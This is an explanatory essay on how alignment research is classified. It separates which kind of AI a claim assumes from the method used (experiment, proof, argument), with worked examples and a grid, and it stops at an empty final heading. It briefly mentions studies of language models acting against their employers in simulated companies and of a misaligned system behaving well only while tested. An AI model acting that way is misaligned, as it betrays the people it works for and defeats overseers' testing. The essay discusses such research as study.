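# "Prosaic" is not "empirical" and "foundational" is not "mathematical": two distinctions in AI alignment research

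## What "prosaic", "foundational", "empirical" and "mathematical" mean in alignment research

AI alignment research is the study of how to build artificial intelligence that tries to do what people want. This definition follows one that Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gave in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. Alignment research varies both in the kind of AI it assumes and in the method it uses. People in the field often merge these two distinctions by sorting research into a "prosaic" camp, which runs experiments on today's models, and a "foundational" camp, which proves theorems.

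A theorem from May 2026 shows the trouble. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and four colleagues (2026), all at ARC, studied multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network. Engineers normally estimate such a network's average output by sampling, which means running it on many random inputs and averaging the results. The ARC researchers instead calculated an estimate from the numbers inside the network, without running it. They proved that for wide enough networks, and when the user wants a fairly precise answer, the calculation matches the accuracy of sampling with a fraction of the computation.

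Neural networks are the technology behind every leading AI system of 2026, so the theorem concerns the current kind of AI. But people tend to classify it by the fact that it is a theorem. MATS, a ten-week research fellowship, sorts its mentors into tracks, and its *Find your fit in AI safety research* lists ARC under "Theory", described as "Foundational research on the mathematical and philosophical principles" of agency and alignment. In its fuller account of the track, MATS contrasts the work with "experimental results on today's models". ARC's fellows share the track with a mentor who studies when one reasoning process should come to trust another, whatever either is made of. Grouping people who can write proofs is a sensible way to match applicants to mentors, but it doesn't show which machines the proofs are about.

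### Neural networks, training and language models

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and passes each sum through a simple function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The weights determine what the network does. The same program might label photographs with one set of weights and play chess with another.

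A computer sets the network's weights through training, starting from random values. It runs the network on examples, measures how bad the outputs are with a formula called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times. Reinforcement learning, a form of training for systems that act, replaces correct answers with a numerical reward for good results.

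A language model is a network trained in this way to predict the next piece of a text. Developers usually then train it to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer's distinctive part, attention, lets it draw on earlier parts of the text as it processes each word. Small multilayer perceptrons, of the same general kind as those in the ARC theorem, sit between the attention layers.

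People choose how a model is trained, but the behaviour that results is much easier to observe than to explain. Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) uses the example of randomly generated mathematics problems. Anyone can give them to GPT-5.6 and count how many it solves, but nobody can work out the rate in advance by analysing how the model works. Christiano divides most current alignment research into three kinds: understanding how training produces misaligned behaviour and adjusting the training, preventing systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, and detecting misalignment. He fears that all of this could stop working before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and puts the chance at 20 to 30 percent.

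### Christiano's definition of prosaic AI

Christiano introduced the word "prosaic" to the field in November 2016, the year before transformers appeared. He applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human thinking. Prosaic AGI, he wrote, would reproduce human behaviour without revealing "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence". He imagined engineers using some variant of reinforcement learning to train a large neural network joined to simple mechanisms such as memory and attention. The word describes how a system is built and doesn't limit how capable it can be. Christiano was mainly worried about prosaic systems that outperform humans. Prosaic alignment is research on aligning AI of this sort.

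The worry arose because reinforcement learning needs a reward that a computer can score, and human wishes are hard to score. Christiano imagined an automated company that maximizes profit. Its shareholders could collect the gains as long as they controlled its hardware and reward signal. But no one knew how to make such a system look after the shareholders' actual interests, or how to govern a world full of such companies that were stronger than their owners and the police.

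He put the chance that people would build prosaic AGI at more than 10 percent. Over the previous thirty years, he noted, learning algorithms with a lot of computation and data had done surprisingly well compared with approaches that require understanding how to think. He thought aligning prosaic AGI was worth working on even if it wasn't the most likely kind. He guessed that an hour of alignment work might matter ten times more if powerful AI arrived within fifteen years than if it came later, and he thought an early AGI was much more likely to be prosaic. He also expected much of the work to apply to other designs, since whatever AGI people eventually built would probably use many of the same techniques.

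Christiano argued against waiting until the systems existed, because the proposals at the time hardly depended on the details that waiting would reveal, such as the exact network design or training algorithm. He also gave a bound on the benefit of waiting in the worst case, where every possible design needs its own solution. Suppose the most likely design has a one in four chance of being the real one. Researchers who work only on that design have a one in four chance of working on the right problem, so knowing the real design in advance would make their effort at most four times as productive. In general, the gain is at most one divided by the probability of the most likely design. That gain is useful, but it hardly justifies doing nothing in the meantime.

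Some researchers, especially at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), another Berkeley non-profit, thought that prosaic AGI could not be aligned and that safety first required a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano answered that no one could justify much confidence in this view. Showing that a problem has no solution requires ruling out every possible solution, and the existing arguments came nowhere near doing so. He added that if the pessimists were right, the world badly needed to know. Solid evidence that prosaic AGI can't be aligned would mean that the problem couldn't be solved after such a system was built, so safety would depend on coordination between the people building it. That evidence might also persuade AI researchers to take another route. Either way, someone had to study prosaic AGI closely. This is the strongest part of the argument, since it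 holds even if the 10 percent figure is well off.

The definition does not concern method. Christiano, who coined the term, found two approaches to alignment appealing but reported that no one knew how to write code for either. He thought prosaic alignment had to start with better ideas, because without them researchers could not tell which experiments to try. His 2016 essay contains no experiments or theorems. Ten years later, in *Returning to ARC*, he judged the essay's picture of future AI a good description of 2026. By then he was leading ARC's mathematical work on the kind of networks he had foreseen. Yet he called that work a backup in case "more prosaic methods break down", using the word more loosely than he had defined it.

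### MIRI and the name "agent foundations"

The other label comes from a research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. MIRI released it in December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014) and later renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014). Rob Bensinger of MIRI later recalled two reasons for the new term. Someone, he thought the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had said it better described the kind of work MIRI did, and MIRI needed to distinguish the agenda from a second one, on machine learning, by Taylor and colleagues (2016). Bensinger wondered whether "agency foundations" would have been better, because the aim was to understand agency, not to build an AI that pursued open-ended goals of its own.

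On its page for the agenda, MIRI explained that it would work on "formal agent foundations" because "little is known about the design or implementation details" of future superintelligent systems. MIRI's sentence combines a reason about which AI to assume with a word, "formal", that describes the method.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to study problems that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would face, whether it arrived in ten years or a hundred. One of them concerns an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, which MIRI researchers later called embedded agency. The standard mathematical model of learning, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, places the learner outside its environment, where it receives a stream of data and predicts what comes next, favouring simple explanations. A real machine runs on hardware inside the world it is trying to predict, and nobody had stated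 equally clearly what it would mean for that machine to learn well.

Their example from decision theory, the study of what makes a choice a good one, is a prisoner's dilemma between a program and its exact copy. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent using ordinary causal reasoning treats the other player's move as fixed and so defects. But identical programs make the same move, so either both cooperate or both defect, and cooperating is better. A good theory would have to account for this logical link between the moves, even when the copy is written in another programming language or does the same thing only 98 percent of the time. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no theory that did so satisfactorily.

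A reasoner is logically uncertain when it knows all the relevant facts but hasn't worked out what follows from them. For example, someone may know every gear in a machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes and still be unable to tell where the ball will land. Standard probability theory can't represent this state, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes.

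The last of these problems is self-reference. An AI that designs a smarter successor might argue that its own reasoning is sound and that the successor reasons the same way, so the successor's reasoning is sound too. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system that includes enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. An agent that relies on formal proof therefore has difficulty justifying trust in a successor that uses the same proof system.

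Readers of the agenda could understandably think that all of this work had to be mathematical. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a system which merely seems to work is not enough, and asked for "a solid formal understanding" of why anyone should trust it. The alignment researcher adamShimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, argued that clearing up confusion matters more than formalizing. He added in the comments that MIRI's work had led him and people he mentored to believe they needed very advanced mathematics to contribute at all. Bensinger replied that the work had "always been about deconfusion", and conceded that MIRI had explained this terribly. He said MIRI's researchers had tried to sketch how to align an AGI, had almost immediately run into puzzles about self-reference and counterfactuals, and had wanted to resolve them so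 that they could return to the sketch.

The agenda's comparison with chess supports Bensinger's account. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and replies. No computer could search the whole tree, so this wasn't a usable program, but it made clear what a chess program should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein hoped to do the same for intelligence in general. The LessWrong post *Plausible cases for HRAD work* discusses "highly reliable agent design", the core of MIRI's agenda, and one of its arguments for the research likewise requires clearer concepts but not precise equations.

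### Experiment, proof and argument

Empirical research supports a claim by running something and observing the result. The 2014 agenda itself uses an example from 2002, when Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search algorithm to evolve an electronic circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal. The result was a makeshift radio that used the tracks of the circuit board to pick up signals from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant would not have produced this circuit.

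Mathematical research supports a claim by proof or calculation. A proof covers exactly the cases that meet its assumptions. The theorems of Wu and colleagues apply to networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions between the layers, as the width grows without limit. They give no guarantee at any particular width, so the team also ran experiments, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains. On networks 256 units wide with four hidden layers, the best versions of the method beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. These networks used ReLU, which isn't a polynomial, so the proofs don't strictly cover them, though Wu and colleagues believe the proofs would extend to them with more effort. Neither the proofs nor the tests cover trained networks.

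Conceptual research supports claims with arguments rather than formal proofs or experiments. It works out what a term should mean, or what follows from certain assumptions. Examples include the case of the program and its copy, which is about agents of any kind, and Christiano's 2016 essay, which is about neural networks.

Christiano told Filan that he differed from the agent foundations researchers mostly in method, though he allowed that the real cause might be different beliefs about AI. He preferred to start from a concrete alignment problem and take up a general notion such as optimization once the problem required it, because by then he would know what he needed from a theory. He found it "scary" to study optimization first, without a clear statement of what he hoped to learn. He did not describe the difference as one between experiments and proofs.

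## Two separate questions: which AI is assumed, and how the research is done

Rob Bensinger ran into the problem with these labels in August 2021, when he tried to fit MIRI's work into a classification adamShimi had just proposed. adamShimi had suggested dividing alignment research into conceptual and applied research instead of speaking of it as one thing. He used "conceptual research" to mean clearing up confusion about notions such as deception, abstraction and power-seeking, and looking for solutions to the problems this uncovers. He used "applied research" to mean testing such ideas experimentally and adapting existing fields, such as reinforcement learning, to alignment.

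adamShimi had a practical reason for the split. When he had earlier suggested founding a journal for alignment research, critics answered that machine learning conferences were accepting more and more safety papers. He now saw that this was true only of applied work. One of the critics, Ryan Carey, had named two papers that were still very hard to publish. "Logical Inductors" is MIRI's work on logical uncertainty and applies to reasoners of any construction. "AI safety via debate" proposes training machine learning systems by having them argue in front of a human judge. adamShimi counted both as conceptual, so his split didn't depend on which kind of AI a paper assumed. Yet when he explained why applied research had grown so much faster, he listed its place within machine learning first and its experiments second, as if the two went together.

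Bensinger first thought that MIRI's work must be conceptual because it was so far from prosaic alignment. But MIRI had also been running software experiments on "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization", outside current machine learning, and he asked where those would fall. adamShimi replied that the experiments were applied and the rest was conceptual, since he meant to sort pieces of research rather than researchers. He found the case interesting because it was applied research without the usual advantages, such as an accepted paradigm and a good chance of publication at big conferences.

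That answer was consistent, but it gave Bensinger no way to express that MIRI was betting on a different kind of AI. He suggested two dimensions, "prosaic AI vs. novel AI" and "whiteboards vs. code". He could then place himself well towards novel AI, though less far than in 2015, and consider separately whether the main obstacles called for whiteboards or code.

adamShimi thought the proposal valuable but no substitute for his own. In his view Bensinger's grid showed which route to aligned AGI people found promising, while his split separated kinds of research that differ in their methods, their standards of evidence and what they need in order to grow. Another alignment researcher, Steven Byrnes, wondered whether "conceptual" just meant work that talks openly about superintelligence, and "applied" meant work on existing algorithms. adamShimi agreed that the clusters looked like that, but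 he insisted that the difference in methods mattered too.

He was right that anyone reviewing a paper or hiring a researcher needs to know the method. But Bensinger's grid already includes the method, as "whiteboards vs. code", so adopting the grid loses little and adds which kind of AI the research assumes. Two of the grid's categories are too broad and need fixing. "Novel AI" covers both theories about every possible agent and plans for one particular machine. "Whiteboards" covers both proofs and informal arguments, which readers check in very different ways.

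### Three steps for classifying a claim

With those repairs, the grid becomes a procedure. It works best on single claims, because one paper may make several and support them differently.

1. For which systems do the researchers intend the claim to hold? This is the assumed AI. It can be AI built by current methods, any agent however people build it, or a specified new design.
2. What would a sceptic have to check? This is the method: an experiment, a proof or calculation, or an argument.
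3. If there was an experiment, on which system did the researchers run it? This is the test system.

Step 1 needs three answers because "foundational", like Bensinger's "novel AI", covers both research on agents in general and research on new designs. A result about any agent also applies to today's language models if they meet its conditions, whereas a result about a new design gives no assurance about them and becomes useful only once someone builds the design. MIRI has both studied agents in general, in *Embedded Agency*, and looked for new ways to build a system, in its software experiments. Bensinger told adamShimi that he hoped the work on agents in general would help researchers find designs whose internal reasoning people can understand and keep within limits, though he expected that such designs "won't look like decision theory".

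Scientist AI is a specified new design from LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, argued for the design in general terms. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, gave a mathematical argument for its safety. Its core is a Predictor, which estimates the probability that a statement about the world is true. The training data distinguish "someone claimed that x" from x itself, so that the Predictor treats people's expressed goals as evidence about those people and doesn't adopt them. Training never rewards a prediction for what happens after people act on it. A guardrail withholds an answer if the Predictor estimates that giving it would raise the probability of a specified harm too much.

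The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a Predictor that is dangerous despite this guardrail. To be dangerous, a Predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that such patterns are rare among the Predictors that training could start from, and that training has no direct tendency to produce them if it does not depend on the consequences of the Predictor's answers. The theorem does not cover ordinary chatbots, because their developers reward them for how their answers affect the people who rate them.

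Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) is a useful guide for step 2. To work out which alignment research people could safely hand over to AI, Carlsmith, a philosopher, sorted it by how people evaluate it. His categories match the three methods in step 2, and he calls research that rests on argument alone conceptual. He thinks people have a good record of judging experimental science and mathematics but a weak record of judging conceptual work, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics suggest. If he is right, a single "whiteboard" category groups mathematics, which is some of the most dependable research, with conceptual work, which is some of the least dependable.

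Carlsmith counts formalizing concepts as conceptual research. A researcher can write a definition of "agent" in symbols without proving anything, and only argument can then show that the definition captures the right idea. Another of his examples is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), in which Rohin Shah and colleagues set out Google DeepMind's overall plan. The plan is for AI built by roughly today's methods, so it is prosaic alignment research, though it rests mainly on argument.

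Step 3 matters because researchers often experiment on one kind of system to learn about another. Sometimes the two are the same. In *Agentic Misalignment*, which Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists among Anthropic's recent work, Aengus Lynch and colleagues put language models in simulated companies and tested whether they would act against their employers. The researchers were worried about language models, so they tested the kind of system they were worried about. But someone with a theory about all agents may also test a language model, because it is the most capable agent available. Unless a catalogue records both the assumed AI and the test system, it will either list this work as research on language models or hide how narrow the evidence is. A single agent that meets all the conditions of a general claim and still behaves differently proves the claim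 false, but a thousand language models that behave as predicted don't establish how a very different machine would behave.

### A paper with both a theorem and an experiment

*General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proves that agents which succeed at a wide enough range of long tasks must have an internal model of the world. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require one, because the world is its own best model. The paper also reports an experiment, which makes it a good test of the three steps.

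The theorem applies to environments with a finite number of states, in which every state can be reached from every other and the agent always sees which state it is in. From any given state, each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A world model is a set of accurate estimates of these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest one. The theorem covers any agent whose chance of achieving each goal up to depth *n* is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, with δ = 0 for a perfect agent.

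The proof extracts the world model by giving the agent goals and watching its first move. Suppose that pushing a door opens it with probability *p*, after which it swings shut. The agent may press button A and then needs the door to open at most *k* times in the next 100 pushes, or it may press B and then needs the door to open more than *k* times. If *p* is 0.3, B is the better choice for every *k* up to 29, and A is better from 30 on. An observer who knows nothing about the door can therefore work out *p* from the point at which the agent switches. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but its success rate limits the mistake. The observer's estimate is never further from *p* than

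√( 2*p*(1 − *p*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent, a depth of 101 and a *p* of 0.3, the limit is about 0.065. It shrinks towards zero as the depth grows, even for an agent that often fails, as long as δ stays below 1. Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can choose perfectly while its choices provide no information about the probabilities.

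In step 1, the assumed AI is any agent that meets the success condition, whatever its architecture or training. Claims about "any agent" usually carry a condition like this, and the record should include it.

There are two claims to check in step 2. The first is the theorem, which a sceptic can check by reading the proof. Richens and colleagues also claimed that their procedure can work on agents that don't meet the success condition, and checking that requires looking at the experiment.

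The systems tested in step 3 were small planning programs, not language models. The researchers generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions and let each program learn from between 500 and 10,000 random moves, training ten programs for each amount of experience. Every group failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the theorem gave no guarantee about them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities fairly well. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced programs to 0.034 for the most experienced.

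This experiment couldn't test the theorem, because the programs didn't meet its condition. It modestly supports the broader claim. The programs planned with an explicit world model that the researchers had built into them, and the experiment showed that the procedure can recover such a model from behaviour alone. It didn't show that the procedure would find a world model in a system whose designers hadn't built one in. Both the theorem and the broader claim belong under "any agent", though the theorem is supported by a proof and the broader claim by an experiment on small planners.

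Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem by proof alone, without a test system. The new version covers agents that choose partly at random and agents that see only part of their environment. It requires δ to be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between A and B would always achieve at least half the best possible success while revealing nothing. Cifuentes also weakened the condition for agents that don't randomize, which need to succeed only at goals that offer at most two alternatives, a far smaller set.

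The extension implies, strangely, that even an agent to which all states look identical must know the probabilities of moving between them. Cifuentes attributes this to the goals, which refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could succeed without knowing anything about the world. The proof does not establish which kind of goal matters for real machines, so that question is left to argument.

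### The grid

These examples, together with the theorem of Wu and colleagues on wide random networks, fill all nine cells.

| Assumed AI | Experiment | Proof or calculation | Argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods | *Agentic Misalignment* (test system: language models) | Wu and colleagues on random networks | Shah and colleagues' plan for Google DeepMind |
| Any agent | Richens and colleagues' extraction test (test system: small planners) | Cifuentes | MIRI's *Embedded Agency* |
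| A specified new design | MIRI's software experiments (test system: new software) | Bengio and colleagues | *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* |

Prosaic alignment is the whole top row. "Foundational" can mean the two lower rows, if it refers to the assumed AI, or the two right-hand columns, if it refers to the method. Only four of the nine cells fit both meanings. A third question is how reliably a technique has to work. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* records this as a "target case", such as average or worst case, following a three-by-three grid by the researcher Richard Ngo.

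### Cases that stay ambiguous

Scientist AI could arguably go in the top row, since the core of its Predictor is a neural network. The choice of row depends on whether the claim relies on what sets the design apart. The safety theorem does, because it requires training that ignores the consequences of predictions, so "New design, built on a neural network" is a fair entry. The design is also incomplete, because Bengio and colleagues list what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm for it.

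The method is also mixed. The proof assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare, and the paper supports this assumption with plausibility arguments. Someone who checked only the mathematics would miss the part most open to doubt, so the entry should read "proof, with an argued assumption".

Two of Byrnes's blog posts are harder to place. adamShimi called "Value loading in the human brain" applied, because it adapts neuroscience to alignment, and "Thoughts on safety in predictive learning" conceptual, although much of it is about existing algorithms. Both are arguments, judged by what a sceptic would check. The assumed AI is less clear. The account of how brains acquire values in "Value loading in the human brain" is relevant to AI only if the AI learns in a similar way. Readers who think today's reinforcement learning is similar enough will put the post under current methods, while others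 will put it under a new, brain-like design. Here it is better to record both readings and the disagreement behind them than to force a choice.

The method used to study an idea can also change over time. Carlsmith points out that as AI has improved, researchers have become able to test hypotheses about deceptive AI that people could once only debate. The original argument should keep its entry and date, and the later experiment should get a separate entry that lists its test system. Some authors never state which systems they have in mind, and for their work "not stated" is a better entry than a guess based on the method.

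## How the two questions came to be treated as one

Researchers who expect advanced AI to resemble today's systems can run experiments on those systems, but researchers who expect a design that nobody has invented yet have no comparable system to test. This is the simplest reason people merge the question of which AI a project assumes with the question of its method, and it has some merit.

AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, a page for newcomers, explicitly links prosaic alignment to empirical work. It starts from Christiano's assumption that AGI will come from known techniques. "Because of this assumption", it says, the research is often "relatively concrete and empirical" and tests proposed alignment techniques on existing systems.

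The claim is accurate only with the word "often". Having a system at hand makes experiments possible, but it also helps mathematicians. A neural network is exactly specified by its weights, so people with access to them can prove things about the network. The theorem of Wu and colleagues depends on this. Some of the proposals that AISafety.info gives as examples also did not begin as experiments. One is debate, which adamShimi counted as conceptual research. Another is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of several copies of an AI, developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats. Christiano made the case for it largely by argument.

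The link is even weaker in the other direction. A theory of all agents covers the agents that already exist, so its supporters can test it on them. But in 2014 the available agents were so limited that few people would have learned much by trying.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) gave a different reason for linking current AI with experiments. He described Christiano's research at ARC as an attempt to solve alignment through "galaxy-brained math proofs", and doubted that it would work because "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical". He expected people to align deep learning systems empirically too, often through crude tricks and intuition. Aschenbrenner kept the two questions separate, since he knew that Christiano was working on deep learning and thought he had chosen the wrong method for it.

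This is a reasonable bet given the record. But the record comes from efforts to improve networks' performance, where engineers can immediately measure whether a change has helped. A misaligned system might behave well only during testing, in which case a good test result would not show that the method had worked.

### MIRI's early dominance

MIRI's *2014 review* (2015) described its core goal since early 2013 as helping to "create a new field of research" on the technical side of getting good outcomes from future AI. For a short time, MIRI did nearly all of that technical research itself. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), by Seb Farquhar, estimated that in 2014 almost all the work in the field took place at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which spent $1.75 million between them. The Oxford institute mostly studied large strategic questions and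 did little technical research. MIRI had a focused technical agenda that put little emphasis on deep learning.

Farquhar counted only organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, so his figures leave out computer scientists who worked for other reasons on related problems, such as verifying that programs do what they should. Still, a newcomer who looked for technical alignment research in 2014 would mostly have found one programme, which both set current methods aside and aimed at formal mathematics. With only one example, nobody could tell which of these traits made it "foundational".

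The next prominent agenda, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) by Dario Amodei and colleagues, differed from MIRI's in both the kind of AI it assumed and its method. It concentrated on current machine learning and on experiments. By then, according to AI Impacts, more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes and total spending had reached about $6.6 million. MIRI still had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows and a budget of $1.75 million. Google DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of them new. Farquhar wanted more people to take up the "Concrete Problems" agenda so that the field would depend less heavily on MIRI's approach. Anyone comparing the two agendas could accurately describe the difference as one of assumed AI or one of method.

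MIRI soon took a position that did not fit well into a single division between "prosaic" and "foundational" research. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a talk at a 2016 conference, introduced Taylor and colleagues' agenda for making future AGI systems reliably do what was intended if they shared many qualities with present-day machine learning systems. MIRI did not regard this as prosaic alignment because, although it thought AGI might descend from current techniques, it expected that aligning AGI would take deep new insights into intelligence.

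### Labels for groups of people

Once each side had its own organisations, meetings and favourite problems, people could use the labels for the researchers on each side. This happened in the comments on John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024). Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought most of the field was "streetlighting", which means studying whatever is easy to study, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

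One commenter agreed about much prosaic work but suggested that one part of it, interpretability (trying to work out what happens inside neural networks), might prove valuable. Wentworth replied that he didn't usually count interpretability as prosaic alignment, because it was "quite different in terms of culture and mindset".

Wentworth was separating two communities here, not two kinds of assumed AI or two methods. Most interpretability researchers study current networks, largely by experiment, so the field would be prosaic on either reading of the word. A remark quoted in the discussion of *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* also treats interpretability as separate from prosaic work. It describes people who outline a complicated prosaic proposal and then ask their listeners to assume great interpretability tools as well.

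The meaning of "prosaic" affected the argument. Wentworth had claimed that prosaic alignment was making no progress on the hard problems. His test was whether a piece of work would still be relevant after people had solved the rest of the problem and several other things had changed in unpredictable ways. If interpretability passes this test, it is a counterexample to his claim only if it counts as prosaic, even though the research is the same either way. The confusion did little harm in this case because the two agreed on the substance. Wentworth thought interpretability could plausibly handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have, and the commenter said he didn't care to argue about the label. But someone who read only the general claim about prosaic alignment would not know that Wentworth had left interpretability out.

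People used the opposite label just as loosely. Another commenter on *The Field of AI Alignment* defended Wentworth's research on natural abstractions as the most promising of the "theoretical/agent-foundation approaches". The natural abstraction hypothesis is that very different minds tend to divide the world into the same high-level concepts. As evidence, the commenter cited an experiment that found that different existing neural networks represented things similarly even on data unlike their training data. The label therefore combined a method, theory, with a broad claim about minds, although the evidence cited for that claim was experimental.

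A reply to this comment drew a useful distinction that the label had hidden. It argued that the mathematical framework might well be right, but even if it is, that doesn't show that any given advanced AI would use these shared concepts widely enough for people to steer it by them. That depends on what actual machines do, so a proof about the framework can't settle it.

Another commenter objected that "theoretical agent-foundations work" lacks reliable feedback, so researchers may produce a lot of good mathematics without ever finding out whether it is useful. The objection is serious, but it applies to a method, theorizing without testing. It applies equally to theorems about today's networks that nobody checks against a real one, and it is much weaker against a theory of agents that people do test. It covers all of agent foundations only if the field is theoretical by definition.

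Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whose work MIRI had supported, described another effect of identifying a research area with its best-known organisation. When MIRI "essentially declared defeat", she wrote, many people concluded that any work in the vein of agent foundations was doomed. Kosoy thought they were wrong, because MIRI also had faults of its own, such as paying too little attention to earlier research and being poorly organised. MIRI's failure is some evidence about the problems it worked on, but it may also reflect these faults.

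Similar language appeared in other discussions that followed Wentworth's post. An organiser of ILIAD, a conference for theoretical alignment research, defended both sides and contrasted "theory" with "prosaic alignment ideas". A reply called the neglected side "foundational/theoretical". Both writers wanted more mathematical work and neither was hostile to experiments, so people used the merged vocabulary because it was common, not simply to attack the other side.

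### The ordinary meaning of "prosaic"

In everyday English, "prosaic" means commonplace or unimaginative. Christiano applied it to a kind of AI, but a reader who has never seen his definition will naturally take "prosaic" in "prosaic alignment" to describe the research. Prosaic research sounds like practical work on modest problems, such as running tests on a chatbot.

The ILIAD organiser switched between the two meanings of "prosaic" within a few lines. After contrasting theory with "prosaic alignment ideas", he predicted that any theory that succeeded would do so by engaging with "mundane, prosaic things". In another forum exchange, one participant wrote that if superintelligence never arrives, prosaic alignment is the only kind there is. Someone replied that Christiano had never meant "prosaic" to imply "dumb".

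In December 2025, forum users came across the grammatical problem while looking for a name for the systems that AI companies build. One had considered "prosaic AI systems" but found it too wordy. Another suggested dropping "systems", and pointed out that by AISafety.info's definition "prosaic AI alignment" "should be parsed as '(prosaic AI) alignment'". If the phrase were parsed as "prosaic (AI alignment)", "prosaic" would describe the work rather than the AI, and would suggest something about the work's method.

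The same user noticed another weakness in the term. If prosaic AI is AI made by scaling up known techniques, every technique becomes prosaic once it is no longer new. He half-jokingly proposed attaching a date, as in "2025!Prosaic AI". A date would help, because a statement that research assumes "current methods" is useful years later only if readers know when it was made. The user who wanted a name disliked the word because nothing in it refers to how the systems work.

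### The case for one line

It may still be reasonable to place research on a single line, since the traits tend to go together for the practical and historical reasons above. Many researchers also changed their minds about both questions at once. One forum commenter described the field's history as a move from "theoretical agent foundations" to "experimental AI alignment", brought about by the success of neural networks in the mid-2010s. Someone who made that move adopted a new view of AI and a new method together, and can use one word for both.

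A short label also saves time. Someone who says they do prosaic alignment gives a fair idea of their daily work, and a student with a general interest in the field doesn't need nine categories. Shared habits matter too, because people who run experiments on language models can use each other's software and review each other's papers. Wentworth used the definition poorly in his remark about culture and mindset, but the difference he pointed to is real.

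Supporters of the single line can also say that the exceptions are rare. An example in every cell of the grid doesn't show how many projects each cell holds, and if nearly all research falls in two of them, a more detailed scheme might not be worth the trouble.

An invented example shows what this defence gets right. Suppose a field has 100 projects, and 80 of them fit the usual pattern. For brevity, the table puts proof and argument in one category, and new designs and theories of any agent in another.

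| Assumed AI | Experiment | Proof or argument | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods | 45 | 10 | 55 |
| Any agent, or a new design | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

Suppose the editor of a catalogue labels the 55 projects in the top row "prosaic" and the other 45 "foundational". A reader who sees only the labels guesses that every prosaic project runs experiments and that no foundational project does. The reader is right about 80 of the 100 projects. Without the labels, the best strategy would be to guess "experiment" every time, which would be right 55 times. The labels add 25 correct guesses, so even a one-word label is useful for forming a rough picture of the field.

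Suppose a mathematician wants to join a project that proves things about current neural networks, and any of the ten projects in the relevant cell would suit. Believing that "foundational" means mathematical, the mathematician reads the 45 foundational entries and finds none of the ten, because the editor filed them under "prosaic". The mathematician might naturally conclude that nobody does such work. A funder who wants to support experiments on general theories of agency and looks for them among the prosaic projects will make the opposite mistake and miss all ten such projects.

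The 80 percent success rate doesn't help these two people, because they are looking for the 20 exceptions, and the label gives the wrong method for every one of them. Even if 95 projects fitted the pattern, a search by label would miss the other five. Funders and new researchers have a special reason to ask about such projects, since one more person may help most on a combination that few people are working on.

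A second editor might sort the same 100 projects by method and call the 55 experimental ones "prosaic". Both catalogues would then list 55 prosaic and 45 foundational projects, even though the editors disagree about 20 of them. Anyone who compared only the totals would think the editors meant the same thing by the two terms.

So the single line is adequate for quickly describing a typical project, but not for finding a particular combination of traits or inferring one trait from the other in a case that matters.

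### When experiments and proofs become cheaper

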